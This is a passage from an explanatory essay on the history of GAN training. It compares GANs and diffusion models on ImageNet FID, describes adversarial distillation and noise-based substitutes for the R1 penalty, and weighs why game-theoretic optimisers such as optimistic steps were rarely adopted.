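Dhariwal and Nichol announced the shift from GANs to diffusion models in the title of their 2021 paper, *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*. The table lists FIDs that Huang and colleagues collected for ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. The second column gives the number of times each model runs its network to make one image.

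| Model | Network runs per image | FID |
|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep (GAN) | 1 | 4.06 |
| ADM, Dhariwal and Nichol's model (diffusion) | 250 | 2.91 |
| EDM (diffusion) | 79 | 2.23 |
| DMD (diffusion, distilled into one step) | 1 | 2.62 |
| R3GAN (GAN) | 1 | 2.09 |

R3GAN's result shows that GANs had not reached their limit when most researchers stopped working on them, but not that GANs could replace current diffusion models. Huang and colleagues did not test R3GAN on larger ImageNet images or on generating images from text, and its samples were slightly less varied than those of many diffusion models.

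Diffusion models generate samples slowly, a major weakness that led researchers to bring back adversarial training as a final stage. In *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2023), Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues trained a diffusion model to produce good images in one to four steps, partly by using feedback from a discriminator. In *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025), Lin, Xia and colleagues trained a pretrained video model further as a GAN generator, which enabled it to produce a two-second video in one step.

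Both methods stabilise the discriminator with R1 or a substitute. R1 requires second derivatives, which are awkward to compute in very large networks, so Lin and colleagues add a little noise δ to a real sample and penalise

(D(x + δ) − D(x))².

If each component of δ has variance c, this averages about c‖∇ₓD‖² for small noise, which is R1 up to a constant factor. The pretrained generator already produces plausible samples, so training starts closer to the setting of the local convergence theorem, though nobody has shown that it starts close enough for the theorem to apply.

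GANs are also still used where data are scarce or speed matters. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses R3GAN to generate synthetic time-lapse images of embryos and cites the model's stability as a reason for choosing it.

### Which explanations hold up

The guarantees for game-theoretic methods cover games unlike a deep GAN, and hardness results rule out a general guarantee. But this cannot have been the deciding reason practitioners neglected these methods, because they accepted spectral normalisation with no convergence theorem and R1 with only a local one.

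Computation explains part of the pattern, since Chekhov GAN, mixtures and unrolled GANs all multiply the work of each update. But optimistic steps, negative momentum and Lookahead add almost no computation, and the three recipes leave them out too. Many researchers also accepted WGAN-GP with five critic steps, which takes more computation than an extragradient step.

Weak evidence probably mattered more. Most tests used toy data, digits or CIFAR-10, often with few seeds, and Brock and colleagues found that settings that were stable at small scale failed at large scale. Someone building a large GAN in 2018 had little reason to expect a gain of a few FID points on CIFAR-10 to carry over, and could get a larger gain from bigger batches. But few seeds alone did not keep a method out of use, since R3GAN's results have no error bars either.

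Simpler regularisers best explain why practice took another route in the early years. On the game that motivated optimistic steps, a modest zero-centred penalty converges much faster than those steps when step sizes are small, and it requires no change to the optimiser. It also limits the discriminator's slopes, which helps with problems other than rotation. A GAN with such a penalty therefore had less to gain from a special update rule.

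Interest in GANs fell when diffusion models took over in 2021, which explains why so few people went back to test the alternatives on better GANs. The decline doesn't explain the original choice of methods, because BigGAN and StyleGAN2 had already set the standard recipes.

Surveys from the period show that game theory produced many proposals but had little influence. The 2019 survey on stabilising GANs covered only a few game-theoretic models. Mohebbi Moghadam, Boroomand and colleagues (2021), in *Games of GANs*, counted about 40 existing GAN surveys and believed theirs was the first to concentrate on game theory. They sorted the proposals by whether they changed the game (to a Stackelberg game, for example), the number of players or the learning method. They called game theory one of the most discussed topics in GAN research, but still listed non-convergence and mode collapse among the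 main obstacles to using GANs.

One possible explanation is that rotation was never the main problem in large GANs. BigGAN's collapse involved memorisation and exploding weights, and most of R3GAN's gain came from network design. Neither has a counterpart in L = θφ. Another is that the game-theoretic methods were never tested fairly. Brock and colleagues published a long list of failed experiments that includes no optimistic or extragradient run, and Huang and colleagues set negative momentum aside without reporting a trial.

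Optimistic Adam is especially worth retesting. Its CIFAR-10 experiments used β₁ = 0.5, which removes almost all of the forecast. The standard recipes have since moved to β₁ = 0, which leaves the forecast intact.

The first reading seems more accurate for GANs that already have a zero-centred penalty, because the penalty damps rotation directly. But Lookahead improved residual GANs on CIFAR-10 and small ImageNet images even after averaging, so some useful gain may remain. A direct comparison would train R3GAN with and without an optimistic step, giving each version the same tuning budget and five seeds. Huang and colleagues needed four days on eight graphics processors for one CIFAR-10 run, so the ten final runs would take 40 days on one such machine.
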